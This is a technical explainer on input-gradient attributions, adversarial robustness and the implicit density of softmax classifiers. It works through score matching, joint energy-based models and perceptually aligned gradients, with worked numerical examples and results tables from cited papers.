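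Like the attribution-based definition, the measure depends on the scale of the logits, so a training method that makes all the logits smaller could reduce the score without moving any attribution from the null block to the digit. The share used by Shah and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the ranking of the pixels.

For photographs, Yang and colleagues use the insertion test, which starts from an image of zeros and restores the pixels in order of attribution, highest first. At each step, they record how much of the network's original output has returned, then calculate the area under the curve. If the top tenth of the pixels brings back 80% of the output for one network and 30% for another, the first network's curve rises sooner and probably covers a larger area.

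A large area means that the highly ranked pixels are enough to produce the output, but they may still be the wrong pixels. If a network recognises waterbirds by the water, a good heat map will rank the water first, and restoring the water will quickly bring back the waterbird logit. So the researcher still has to look at which pixels were ranked first. The partly restored images are also unlike anything in the training set, so the curve may partly reflect how the network handles strange inputs.

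### Why a heat map can change when the prediction doesn't

A more serious problem with reading stability as robustness is that attributions can change drastically even if the network's output does not. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) defines an attribution attack as a small change to an image that alters the heat map but leaves the predicted class the same. An attacker could, for example, make the heat map for a medical scan highlight an irrelevant region.

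The explanation is that a ReLU network is made up of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. The output is nearly the same on either side of an edge, but the gradient can point in a completely different direction. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has one such edge, where the two pixels are equal. The inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) lie on opposite sides of it, and the output is 0.51 for both. The table shows the attributions of the two pixels, with a baseline of zero and a noise level of 0.1.

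| Method | Input (0.51, 0.50) | Input (0.50, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.01 and 0 | 0 and 0.01 |
| Input gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 and 0 | 0 and 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.53 and 0.47 | 0.47 and 0.53 |

A change of 0.01 per pixel moves all the credit from one pixel to the other under both the plain gradient and integrated gradients, so both pixels would look non-robust by the test of Yang and colleagues. Yet the function is very stable, since no change of 0.01 per pixel can move its output by more than 0.01. Occlusion scores change little in absolute terms, but only because each pixel can stand in for the other, which leaves neither with much credit.

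Wang and colleagues show that SmoothGrad is steadier because it equals the plain gradient of a blurred version of the function. If the output never exceeds $F$ in size, the SmoothGrad maps of two images differ by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ times the distance between the images. More noise makes the map more stable but blurs the function more, so the map describes the actual network less closely. In their tests on normally trained networks, SmoothGrad and a similar method with uniform noise resisted attacks better than plain and integrated gradients on most measures.

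Shah and colleagues point out that stability and accuracy are separate properties of an explanation. A method that returned the same heat map for every image would be stable but useless. If a network responds differently to two nearly identical images, an accurate method should give them different heat maps. An unstable attribution may therefore come from the network's use of the feature or from the way the method handles an edge, and the heat map alone doesn't show which.

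### Training networks to have stable attributions

One remedy is to smooth the network. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of an output with respect to the pixels, describes how quickly the gradient changes. Wang and colleagues penalise its largest eigenvalue, which approximately limits how much the gradient can change within a small distance of an input. Attacks on one attribution method were also less likely to work on another when the network was smoother.

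A small Hessian isn't enough, though. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, point out that people normalise heat maps before looking at them, so direction matters more than size. Suppose the gradients at two neighbouring images are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. If training divides all the logits by 10, the distance falls to 0.14, but the gradients are still at right angles and the normalised heat maps are as different as before. Joo and colleagues show that, for a small step $\epsilon$, the cosine distance between neighbouring gradients is at most about

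$$\frac{\epsilon\,\lVert H \rVert_F}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert_2}$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $\lVert H \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A penalty that shrinks the Hessian and the gradient together leaves this limit unchanged. They therefore penalise both the distance and the angle between neighbouring gradients, and report much more stable heat maps on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class version of ImageNet without much loss of accuracy.

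An approach that needs less computation is to raise the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, argue that large steps lead training to solutions where the loss is less sharply curved, first with respect to the parameters and then with respect to the pixels. Their proof assumes that training is near convergence and that a certain ratio inside the network doesn't fall as the learning rate rises.

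They measured sensitivity by searching for a small image change that turned the normalised heat map as far as possible, with a deduction if the network's output changed too. A score of 0 means the heat map kept its direction, and 2 means it reversed. The results below are for a ResNet50 on Imagenette, a small dataset of photographs.

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
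| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 |
| Smoother activations, trained from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Smoother activations, swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |

The high learning rate did about as well as the gradient penalty, which took roughly four times as long to train. For the last row, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smoother function after training. This made the heat maps perfectly stable, so the method would rank first on stability alone, but the network's accuracy fell to chance.

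The gains were smaller for a vision transformer, where sensitivity fell from 0.11 to 0.07. The gains often didn't carry over to heat maps built from its attention weights, which describe how strongly the network draws on each patch of the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch, so it is unclear whether a higher learning rate would help on full ImageNet or with pretrained transformers. They also measured only whether the heat maps were stable, not whether the networks had stopped using non-robust features.

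### From a heat map to a claim about reliance

Attribution is most useful when a suspected feature has its own pixels. If a bird classifier's heat maps repeatedly highlight the water, there is good reason to suspect that it relies on the background. Attribution is less useful for CelebA-Hair, because signs of gender are spread across the face and can include the shape of the hair itself. For the ripple in the fur, a heat map can at most show that the dog's flank matters.

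People may miss a problem even when a heat map contains a clue. Shah and colleagues describe a study by Adebayo and others in which participants failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

Showing that a classifier relies on a pattern still requires changing the pattern itself. For the bird classifier, one could replace the water behind a bird with a meadow. If the answer changes from "waterbird" to "landbird" in many such pairs, the classifier relies on the background, whether or not its heat maps are stable. For a faint texture, the change has to be made within a perturbation budget, because no region of the image contains only the texture.

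## What probability density does a classifier imply?

Most of the heat maps in the last section come from the logits, which contain information that the network's predictions don't. Softmax cancels any amount added equally to every logit, so two networks can give every label the same probability on every image and still have different logits. The implicit density uses this extra information by treating the logits as a measure of how likely the image itself is. Yang and colleagues base their penalty on this density. The density is defined by the model, however, and nothing in ordinary training makes it match the distribution of real images.

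### From logits to a density

Bridle, in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, derived softmax from probability densities. If we know the likelihood of each class, meaning how probable the observed data would be given that class, and the classes are equally common, then by Bayes' rule the probability of each class is its likelihood divided by the sum of all the likelihoods. A network's raw outputs can be negative, so Bridle exponentiated them before dividing, and he called the result softmax.

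Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, go the other way and obtain a density from the logits of any classifier. They define the joint density of an image $x$ and a class $i$ as

$$p_\theta(x, y=i) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{Z_\theta}, \qquad Z_\theta = \sum_j \int e^{z_j(x)}\,dx$$

The constant $Z_\theta$ makes the total probability equal 1. It depends on the parameters $\theta$ but not on the image. It is finite if the pixel values have a fixed range, but computing it would require integrating over every possible image, which is not feasible for a real network.

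Summing over the classes gives the marginal density of the image:

$$p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}{Z_\theta}$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class given the image is the joint density divided by the marginal density. The constant cancels, leaving softmax:

$$p_\theta(y=i \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(x,y=i)}{p_\theta(x)} = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

Yang and colleagues give the same derivation, except that their constant integrates over only one class. With $C$ classes, the joint density would then add up to $C$ instead of 1. This error doesn't affect their penalty, because the constant disappears from every gradient.

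The earlier dog photograph has logits of 2 and 0, so its exponentials sum to 8.39. A second photograph with two logits of 1 has a sum of 5.44, so the model gives the first photograph 1.54 times the density of the second. Adding 10 to only the first photograph's logits would multiply its sum by about 22,000 without changing the probability of "dog". Grathwohl and colleagues call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits.

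### Why the density need not match real images

This is called an energy-based model, and the energy of an image is the negative logarithm of the summed exponentials of its logits. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes how training such a model as a density lowers the energy of real data and raises it elsewhere, which requires drawing samples from the model. Cross-entropy training neither lowers the energy of real data nor raises it elsewhere. According to *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021), nothing in softmax classifier training pushes the common level of the logits to follow the image's content.

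Bridle gives an early example of a classifier that improved as its density fit the data less well. His speech data had two measurements per example and ten classes, and he modelled each class as a round Gaussian cloud. Centring each cloud on its class average gives the best fit these clouds allow, and the resulting classifier got 68% of new examples right. Training then moved the centres to improve classification, and accuracy rose to 78%.

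The centres can also move without affecting classification. For example, two Gaussian clouds with variance 1 in both directions, centred on (1, 0) and (−1, 0), have log-densities that differ by $2x_1$ at a point $(x_1, x_2)$. If both centres move up by 5, to (1, 5) and (−1, 5), the difference is still $2x_1$, so every class probability stays the same. The labels alone therefore can't show which pair of clouds is closer to the data.

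### Three gradients

The unknown constant $Z_\theta$ makes the joint density hard to use, but the gradient of its logarithm is easy to compute. The logarithm is $z_i(x) - \log Z_\theta$, and since $\log Z_\theta$ doesn't depend on the pixels, its gradient with respect to them is the logit gradient, $\nabla_x z_i(x)$.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the same holds for the density of images within one class:

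$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x \mid y=i) = \nabla_x z_i(x)$$

Like Yang and colleagues, they assume that all classes are equally likely, but the result holds without this assumption. The class-conditional density is the joint density divided by $p_\theta(y=i)$. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that this probability is the same for every image, so its gradient with respect to the image is zero.

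Differentiating the logarithm of the summed exponentials gives the gradient of the log marginal density:

$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) = \frac{\sum_j e^{z_j}\,\nabla_x z_j}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \sum_j p_j\,\nabla_x z_j$$

This is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by the softmax probabilities. The same average appeared earlier in the formula for the loss gradient, which we can now write as

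$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) - \nabla_x z_y$$

For the pixel in the first section's example, the weighted average was 2.52, which is also how fast the log marginal density rises as the pixel gets brighter.

A small marginal gradient doesn't imply a small loss gradient. For example, a classifier with two input pixels and two classes can have logits $a \cdot x$ and $-a \cdot x$, with $a = (2, 4)$. Both logit gradients have a norm of √20, or about 4.47, everywhere. If the true class has logit $a \cdot x$ and probability $p$, the marginal gradient is $(2p-1)a$ and the loss gradient is $-2(1-p)a$. At $p = 1/2$, the marginal gradient is zero, but the loss gradient is $-a$, which has a norm of about 4.47.

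| Probability of the true class | Norm of the logit gradient | Norm of the marginal gradient | Norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.47 | 3.58 | 8.05 |
| 0.5 | 4.47 | 0 | 4.47 |
| 0.9 | 4.47 | 3.58 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 4.47 | 4.46 | 0.009 |

Where the two classes are equally probable, their logit gradients point in opposite directions and cancel, so the marginal density is locally flat. Yet the classifier is easiest to fool there. At (0, 0), raising both pixels by 0.1 moves the probability of the first class from 0.5 to 0.77.

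When the network classifies an image with high confidence, the marginal gradient nearly equals the logit gradient of the winning class, and the loss gradient is nearly zero. Penalties on the three gradients therefore act on different images, even in the same network.

The example also shows that an implicit density can be odd. If pixel values range from −1 to 1, the density is highest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where both pixels are as extreme as possible. If training still produced $a = (2, 4)$, those peaks would be in the same place wherever the real data lay.

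### From stable attributions to a smooth density

Yang and colleagues link this density to non-robust features. A robust feature has much the same attribution from one image to the next, so the logits of a network that relies on robust features should vary smoothly. The marginal density is a function of the logits, so it should be smooth too. Non-robust features make the logits fluctuate and should therefore produce large density gradients, which training can penalise.

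Attribution and density are closely related. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that altering pixels changes a logit by the logarithm of a density ratio. If masking a dog's ear in a photograph lowers the dog logit by 1.2, the model's density for dogs is $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, times as high for the intact photograph as for the masked one.

The step from stable attributions to small gradients is weaker, because a feature can have either one without the other. Suppose the dark tip of a dog's nose covers one pixel, always with a brightness of 0.2, and the dog logit gives that pixel a weight of 5. The attribution is always 1, so the feature is perfectly robust by this definition, but its gradient is 5. Now suppose the logit also gives a weight of 0.01 to each of 1,000 background pixels. Their total attribution is very unstable, ranging from 0 when the background is black to 10 when it is white,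 but the norm of their gradient is only 0.32. A gradient penalty would mainly reduce the network's use of the nose.

The reverse argument is sounder when the changes are small. If the norm of a logit's gradient never exceeds $G$, moving an image by a distance $\delta$ changes the logit by at most $G\delta$. An attribution is the difference between the logits for the intact and masked images, so it changes by at most $2G\delta$. Small gradients throughout the image space thus guarantee stable attributions under small changes, but a training penalty measures gradients only at or near the training images.

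Smooth logits imply a smooth marginal density, because the marginal gradient is an average of the logit gradients and can't be longer than the longest of them. The converse doesn't hold, because the logit gradients can cancel in the average. In the two-pixel classifier, they have length 4.47 at equal probabilities, but the marginal gradient is zero. To conclude that smoothing the density makes the logits smooth, one would have to rule out this kind of cancellation.

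Even if both steps held, a gradient penalty would not separate robust features from non-robust ones. A network that uses a feature has to change its logits when the feature changes, so robust features also produce gradients. The penalty can separate patterns by their size in pixel terms. If changing a pattern moves a logit by 2, then at some point between the original and changed images, the gradient's norm must be at least 2 divided by the $L_2$ size of the change. The invented numbers below show how much this minimum can vary.

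| Change to the image | Pixel values affected | Change in each | $L_2$ size | Minimum gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the ripple in the fur | 1,000 | 3/255 | 0.37 | 5.4 |
| Cover the ear | 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Turn water into land | 10,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1 |

A penalty on logit gradients should therefore discourage the faint ripple more than the ear, so there is good reason to expect some protection against small attacks. By the same reasoning, it should discourage the background least, even though the background is the spurious feature. Yang and colleagues rely on background attributions varying between images, but the size of a gradient at one image doesn't measure that variation.

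### Adding the same function to every logit

A more basic problem is that the density can change while the classifier's decisions stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret consider an arbitrary function $g(x)$ that returns one number per image, and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde z_i(x) = z_i(x) + g(x)$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because softmax cancels it. The loss and its gradient also stay the same at every image, but each logit gradient changes by $\nabla_x g$. Since $g$ is arbitrary, someone could choose it to make a heat map of logit gradients highlight almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that logits and their gradients, on their own, reveal nothing meaningful about how the classifier decides.

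The attribution-based definition of a robust feature has the same weakness, because it uses logits. If $g$ depends only on the null block in BlockMNIST and fluctuates from image to image, the block will have a large and unstable attribution in every logit but no effect on any prediction. Such a shift can't fully explain the feature leakage that Shah and colleagues found, because they also checked their results with loss gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring how removing pixels changes the class probabilities or the accuracy, not the logits.

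Loss gradients can also mislead, for a different reason. They can't change while the loss stays exactly the same everywhere, but a very small change in the loss can change them a lot. Srinivas and Fleuret add a fine ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by as much as 10.

One can take the shift argument a step further than Srinivas and Fleuret do and apply it to the marginal density. Adding $g$ to every logit multiplies the unnormalised density by $e^{g(x)}$. Now choose

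$$g(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$$

The new logits are the logarithms of the class probabilities, so their exponentials add up to 1 for every image. The marginal density is therefore flat, and its gradient is zero everywhere. But the class probabilities haven't changed, so every adversarial example that fooled the old network also fools the new one.

For the dog photograph, the shift changes the logits from 2 and 0 to −0.13 and −2.13. In the two-pixel classifier, when the true class has a probability of 0.9, the shift reduces the marginal gradient from 3.58 to 0 and leaves the loss gradient at 0.89. The shift can be made without retraining by adding log-softmax, a standard operation in machine-learning software, after the last layer.

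A flat marginal density is therefore not evidence of robustness. A network can flatten the density by adding the same value to all of an input's logits, which leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged. In principle, a network could reduce a penalty on the marginal gradient to zero and still rely on every non-robust feature it used before. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks trained with such a penalty do this.

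A penalty on the logit gradient of the correct class has a similar loophole. Subtracting the largest logit from all the logits makes the largest one zero for every image, so its gradient is zero too. If the network classifies all its training images correctly, the penalty on those images is then zero. A penalty on the loss gradient doesn't have this loophole, because the shift leaves that gradient unchanged.

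A close match to the real distribution of images would prove just as little. For any positive density $q(x)$, adding $\log q(x) - \log \sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$ to every logit makes $q$ the network's marginal density without changing its class probabilities. In principle, therefore, a very fragile classifier could have a perfect model of how likely each image is.

Because $g$ can be chosen freely, the training loss doesn't require logit gradients to highlight recognisable parts of the image, yet in ordinary networks they often do. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the model's class-conditional densities may be close to the real ones, and that the usual training algorithm may keep gradients small as a side effect.

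### Fitting the density to the data

To test their idea, Srinivas and Fleuret needed a way to bring the implicit density closer to the data without knowing $Z_\theta$. They used score matching, which Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, proposed for exactly this kind of model. The score is the gradient of the log-density with respect to the data. Score matching minimises the average squared distance between the model's score and that of the data:

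$$J(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\big\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(x) - \nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}}(x) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Nobody knows the score of real images, but Hyvärinen showed that it isn't needed. Multiplying out the square gives the squared norm of the model's score, a constant that doesn't depend on $\theta$, and a product of the two scores. Since $p_{\text{data}}\,\nabla_x \log p_{\text{data}} = \nabla_x p_{\text{data}}$, integration by parts moves the derivative in that product from the data density to the model's score. If the data density fades out towards the edges of the space, the result is

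$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p_\theta(x)\big) + \tfrac12\big\lVert \nabla_x \log p_\theta(x)\big\rVert_2^2\Big] + \text{const}$$

Both remaining terms depend only on the model's derivatives at the data points. The gradient-norm term is half the squared length of the score. The trace term is the sum of the second derivatives and is negative where the log-density curves downwards, as it does at a peak.

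Hyvärinen uses a Gaussian to show why both terms are necessary. In one dimension, let the model's unnormalised density be $e^{-mx^2/2}$, where a larger $m$ means a narrower peak, and suppose the data have mean 0 and variance 4. The model's score is $-mx$ and its second derivative is $-m$, so apart from the constant the objective is

$$J(m) = -m + \tfrac12 m^2 \times 4 = -m + 2m^2$$

The gradient-norm term, $2m^2$, is smallest at $m = 0$, where the density is flat. The whole objective is smallest at $m = 0.25$, which gives the model a variance of 4, the same as the data's. Hyvärinen shows that score matching estimates a Gaussian of any dimension by the sample mean and sample covariance.

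A penalty on the marginal gradient resembles the gradient-norm term without the trace term, so it pushes the density towards being flat rather than towards the distribution of real images. The cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on the marginal density, so it can't replace the trace term.

Srinivas and Fleuret apply score matching to the class-conditional density, whose score is the logit gradient. The trace term is expensive for images, because even a CIFAR photograph has 3,072 pixel values and so 3,072 second derivatives to add up. They estimate it by adding a little Gaussian noise $v$, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and measuring how the logit changes:

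$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2 z_i(x)\big) \approx \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_v\big[z_i(x+v) - z_i(x)\big]$$

The noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so the slope of the logit averages out and only the curvature remains. For the Gaussian above, the average change in the log-density is $-m\sigma^2/2$, so the formula correctly gives $-m$. Each noisy copy of the image requires only one more run through the network.

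Two practical problems remain. The linear pieces of a ReLU network have no curvature, so Srinivas and Fleuret replace the ReLUs with a smoother function. Because the training set is finite, the model can also lower the trace term without limit by placing an ever sharper spike of density on each training image. They discourage this with a small penalty on the square of the trace.

Even if the model's joint density of images and labels matched the real one exactly, the classifier might not be robust. Softmax would return the true class probabilities, so no classifier could be more accurate on ordinary images. But the most accurate classifier can be extremely fragile, as it is on the toy distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

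## Does the link between density and robustness hold in experiments?

In principle, a network's marginal density can be flat, or can match real images perfectly, while the network stays as easy to fool as before. Experiments have to show whether trained networks behave like this, and they bear on three claims that are easy to confuse:

- The density is smooth, meaning that the gradient of its logarithm is small around real images.
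- The density fits the data, meaning that it is high where real images are common and low elsewhere.
- The gradients point along the data, meaning that following them turns one plausible image into another instead of adding a pattern that no camera would record.

A network can satisfy one of these without the others. Adding log-softmax after the last layer makes the density constant, which is perfectly smooth but doesn't fit the data. A good fit may rule out smoothness. If real images scatter around a surface in pixel space with a standard deviation of 0.01, then at a distance of 0.02 from the surface, a perfectly fitted log-density has a gradient of magnitude 0.02/0.01², or 200. If all real images lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, the logit $x_1 + x_2$ has a gradient that points along the line, but its density keeps rising past the last real image.

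### Changing the density on purpose

Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 in four ways. They trained the first network normally, the second with score matching added to the loss, and the third with only a penalty on the logit gradient added. For the fourth, they used what they call anti-score-matching, which rewards a large trace term up to a cap. This makes the log-density curve upwards at the training images.

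The ratio between the densities of a noisy image and the original can be computed from only two logits. On average, the ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, so its density fit the real images poorly. Anti-score-matching made this worse. With score matching or the gradient penalty, the density stayed stable under more noise.

Srinivas and Fleuret also generated images by starting from random pixels and repeatedly changing them to raise one class's logit. They then used a separately trained network to classify the images.

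| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the last two networks were smoother and less noisy. The same two networks had logit gradients that looked most like the object in the photograph. Anti-score-matching gave the noisiest gradients.

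To test the heat maps, Srinivas and Fleuret set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy remained. This test often uses the change in the logit instead, but they avoided it because it measures a ratio of implicit densities, and a network could do well just because its density is flat.

Accuracy fell least for the networks trained with score matching and the gradient penalty. Since these networks might just tolerate missing pixels better, Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test on the ordinary network alone, using each network's gradients in turn to choose which pixels to remove. Gradients from the score-matched and penalised networks identified the unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did, probably because they mark the regions that matter in the photographs regardless of which network classifies them.

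Srinivas and Fleuret changed the training and saw the gradients change, which is causal evidence that such penalties alter gradient structure. Lower accuracy can't explain the noisy gradients, since anti-score-matching reduced accuracy less than score matching did. But the experiment doesn't show that a better fit is responsible. The gradient penalty did about as well as score matching, even though it has no trace term and so doesn't optimise the fit.

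The ranking of those two is uncertain. With better settings, score matching reached 75.37% accuracy and a recognition score of 85.64%. In the same trials, a tenfold change in the term that stabilises training moved the recognition score from 41% to 73%, while accuracy changed by only one point.

These tests used random noise and missing pixels, not adversarial attacks. Srinivas and Fleuret only conjecture that score matching has effects similar to those of adversarial training.

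### One network as classifier and density model

Grathwohl and colleagues had already trained a network to classify images and fit their density at the same time. They call it a joint energy-based model, or JEM. For each photograph $x$ with label $y$, training lowers

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;+\; \log\sum_j e^{z_j(\hat x)} \;-\; \log\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}$$

where $\hat x$ is an image that the network itself generates. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other two raise the density of the photograph and lower that of the generated image. To make $\hat x$, the method takes random noise, or more often an image saved from an earlier round, and changes it in 20 steps. Each step moves the pixels in the direction that raises the marginal density and adds a little noise. Once generated images have the same density as photographs on average, the last two terms cancel.

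On CIFAR-10, the joint model was 92.9% accurate, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Grathwohl and colleagues attacked 300 test images with PGD and found the joint model considerably more robust than the ordinary one, though less robust than adversarially trained networks at many budgets. Robustness rose further when they moved each attacked image a few steps towards higher density before classifying it. Attacks that use no gradients were less successful than PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking.

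The model's density fitted the data only loosely. The model gave a random CIFAR-10 photograph a higher density than a random picture of a house number 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 100 generated images with the highest density were all cars.

Training was also unstable. Occasionally a saved image had a much higher energy than the others and changed the parameters so much that training diverged. Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart from a saved copy of the network, lower the learning rate or double the number of generation steps. They also noticed that newly started images nearly always looked like frogs and long-lived ones like cars, so the network had linked the class to the number of steps taken.

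*Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) describes an earlier network, trained as a density for each class. Unlike the later model, it was still more robust than an adversarially trained network at very large budgets when Grathwohl and colleagues attacked it with a stronger version of PGD. However, it classified only 49.6% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, so it is of little practical use.

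### Comparing the energies of clean, attacked and generated images

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, compared the energies of clean, attacked and generated CIFAR-10 images to look for the source of this robustness. Clean images had nearly the same energies as attacked images in adversarially trained networks, and nearly the same energies as generated images in joint models. The table gives the average difference in energy between a clean image and its attacked version. SADAJEM is a later kind of joint model.

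| Training | Average energy gap | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADAJEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| Adversarial, with TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |

A smaller gap goes with higher robustness in every row of the table, but this is only a correlation, and partly a trivial one. Jiang and colleagues plot the joint energy of an image and a label, which is the negative of that label's logit. If the table uses the same energy and the correct label, the gap is how much the attack lowers the correct label's logit, so a robust network should have a small gap. The gap also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing all the ordinary network's logits by 10 would reduce its gap to 1.02, about the same as for TRADES, without changing its decisions.

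Their training method, EB-JDAT, is a better test because it changes the energies directly. It combines three parts:

- It fits the density to clean images, using generated images as JEM does.
- It searches for a small change that raises an image's energy, then adjusts the network to close the gap.
- It trains the network to classify the attacked images correctly.

The middle part is a problem with two nested steps, like adversarial training, but with energy in place of the loss:

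$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\tilde x}\big(E_\theta(\tilde x \mid x) - E_\theta(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the altered image, which has to stay within the perturbation budget, and the search takes five steps.

On CIFAR-10, the best version was 90.37% accurate on ordinary images and 66.12% accurate under AutoAttack. (The introduction gives 68.76% for AutoAttack, but the detailed results list that as the PGD-20 figure.) Jiang and colleagues ran nine adversarial training methods on the same architecture, and the strongest reached 55.52%. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 35.57%, against 30.93% for the best alternative. On 100 ImageNet classes, with images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, robust accuracy was 32.40%.

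Jiang and colleagues switched parts off to find out which one was responsible. In the results below, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better.

| Parts used | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying attacked images | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| The same, plus closing the energy gap | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
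| The same, plus fitting clean images | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

Fitting the density to clean images left robust accuracy unchanged. Closing the energy gap added less than two points, but it also prevented training from collapsing at epoch 41. The network trained only to classify attacked images already beat the best of the nine other methods by more than seven points, so most of the advantage over those methods must come from details of the set-up other than the two density terms.

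Comparisons between joint models also suggest that a better fit is not what makes a network robust. Under AutoAttack, Jiang and colleagues measured robust accuracy of only 4.28% for the original JEM but 41.06% for JEM++, a faster and more stable version, even though the two generate images of similar quality (FIDs of 38.40 and 37.12). *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) had earlier combined joint and adversarial training, and the resulting network reached only 28.43% in the same comparison.

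The high robust accuracy of EB-JDAT also needs an independent check. Accuracy falls steadily as the attack budget grows, from 80.28% at 4/255 to 2.29% at 32/255, as it should. But the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change failed on nearly every image the network had classified correctly. Attacks made on a different network reduced accuracy to 39.06%, while direct attacks reduced it only to about 64%. Transferred attacks are normally weaker than direct ones, so this could be a sign of gradient masking. However, TRADES showed the same reversal, so the transfer test may have been harder for some other reason.

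### Why robust networks have gradients that look like the image

Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks resemble the object in the photograph, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Researchers call gradients that resemble the object "perceptually aligned". These gradients are useful in practice because following them can turn a picture of a dog into a passable picture of a cat.

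Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain them geometrically. They assume that real images lie on a thin, curved surface in pixel space, called the data manifold. At any image, a small change can be split into a part along the surface, which gives another plausible image, and a part at right angles to it, which doesn't. A network is off-manifold robust if its output $f$, such as one class probability, responds little to the second part:

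$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2} \le \rho$$

Here $u$ is random noise and $u_{\text{off}}$ is the part of it that leaves the surface. The gradient is aligned with the surface if little of it points off the surface:

$$\frac{\lVert \nabla f - \nabla_{\text{on}} f\rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f\rVert^2} \le \rho$$

The equivalence theorem states that for very small Gaussian noise, a network satisfies one condition exactly when it satisfies the other, with the same $\rho$. This is because a tiny change $u$ moves the output by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the average squared movement is about $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$, or $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla_{\text{off}} f\rVert^2$ if the noise is restricted to directions off the surface, and $\sigma^2$ cancels when the second is divided by the first. For example, if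 real two-pixel images lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$ and the gradient is (3, 1), its part along the line is (2, 2) and its part off the line is (1, −1). The off-line part has squared length 2 and the full gradient has squared length 10, so both ratios are 0.2.

The theorem describes one property in two ways, so it doesn't explain why robust training produces it. Srinivas and colleagues offer a plausible reason for one example, a gradient penalty. The squared gradient norm is the sum of an on-surface and an off-surface part. A network's output must change along the surface to classify the training images, so shrinking the on-surface part raises the loss. Shrinking the off-surface part doesn't raise it, because no training images lie off the surface. A penalty that treats all directions alike should therefore remove mostly off-surface sensitivity, though Srinivas and colleagues don't prove this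 for deep networks.

### Signal and distractor

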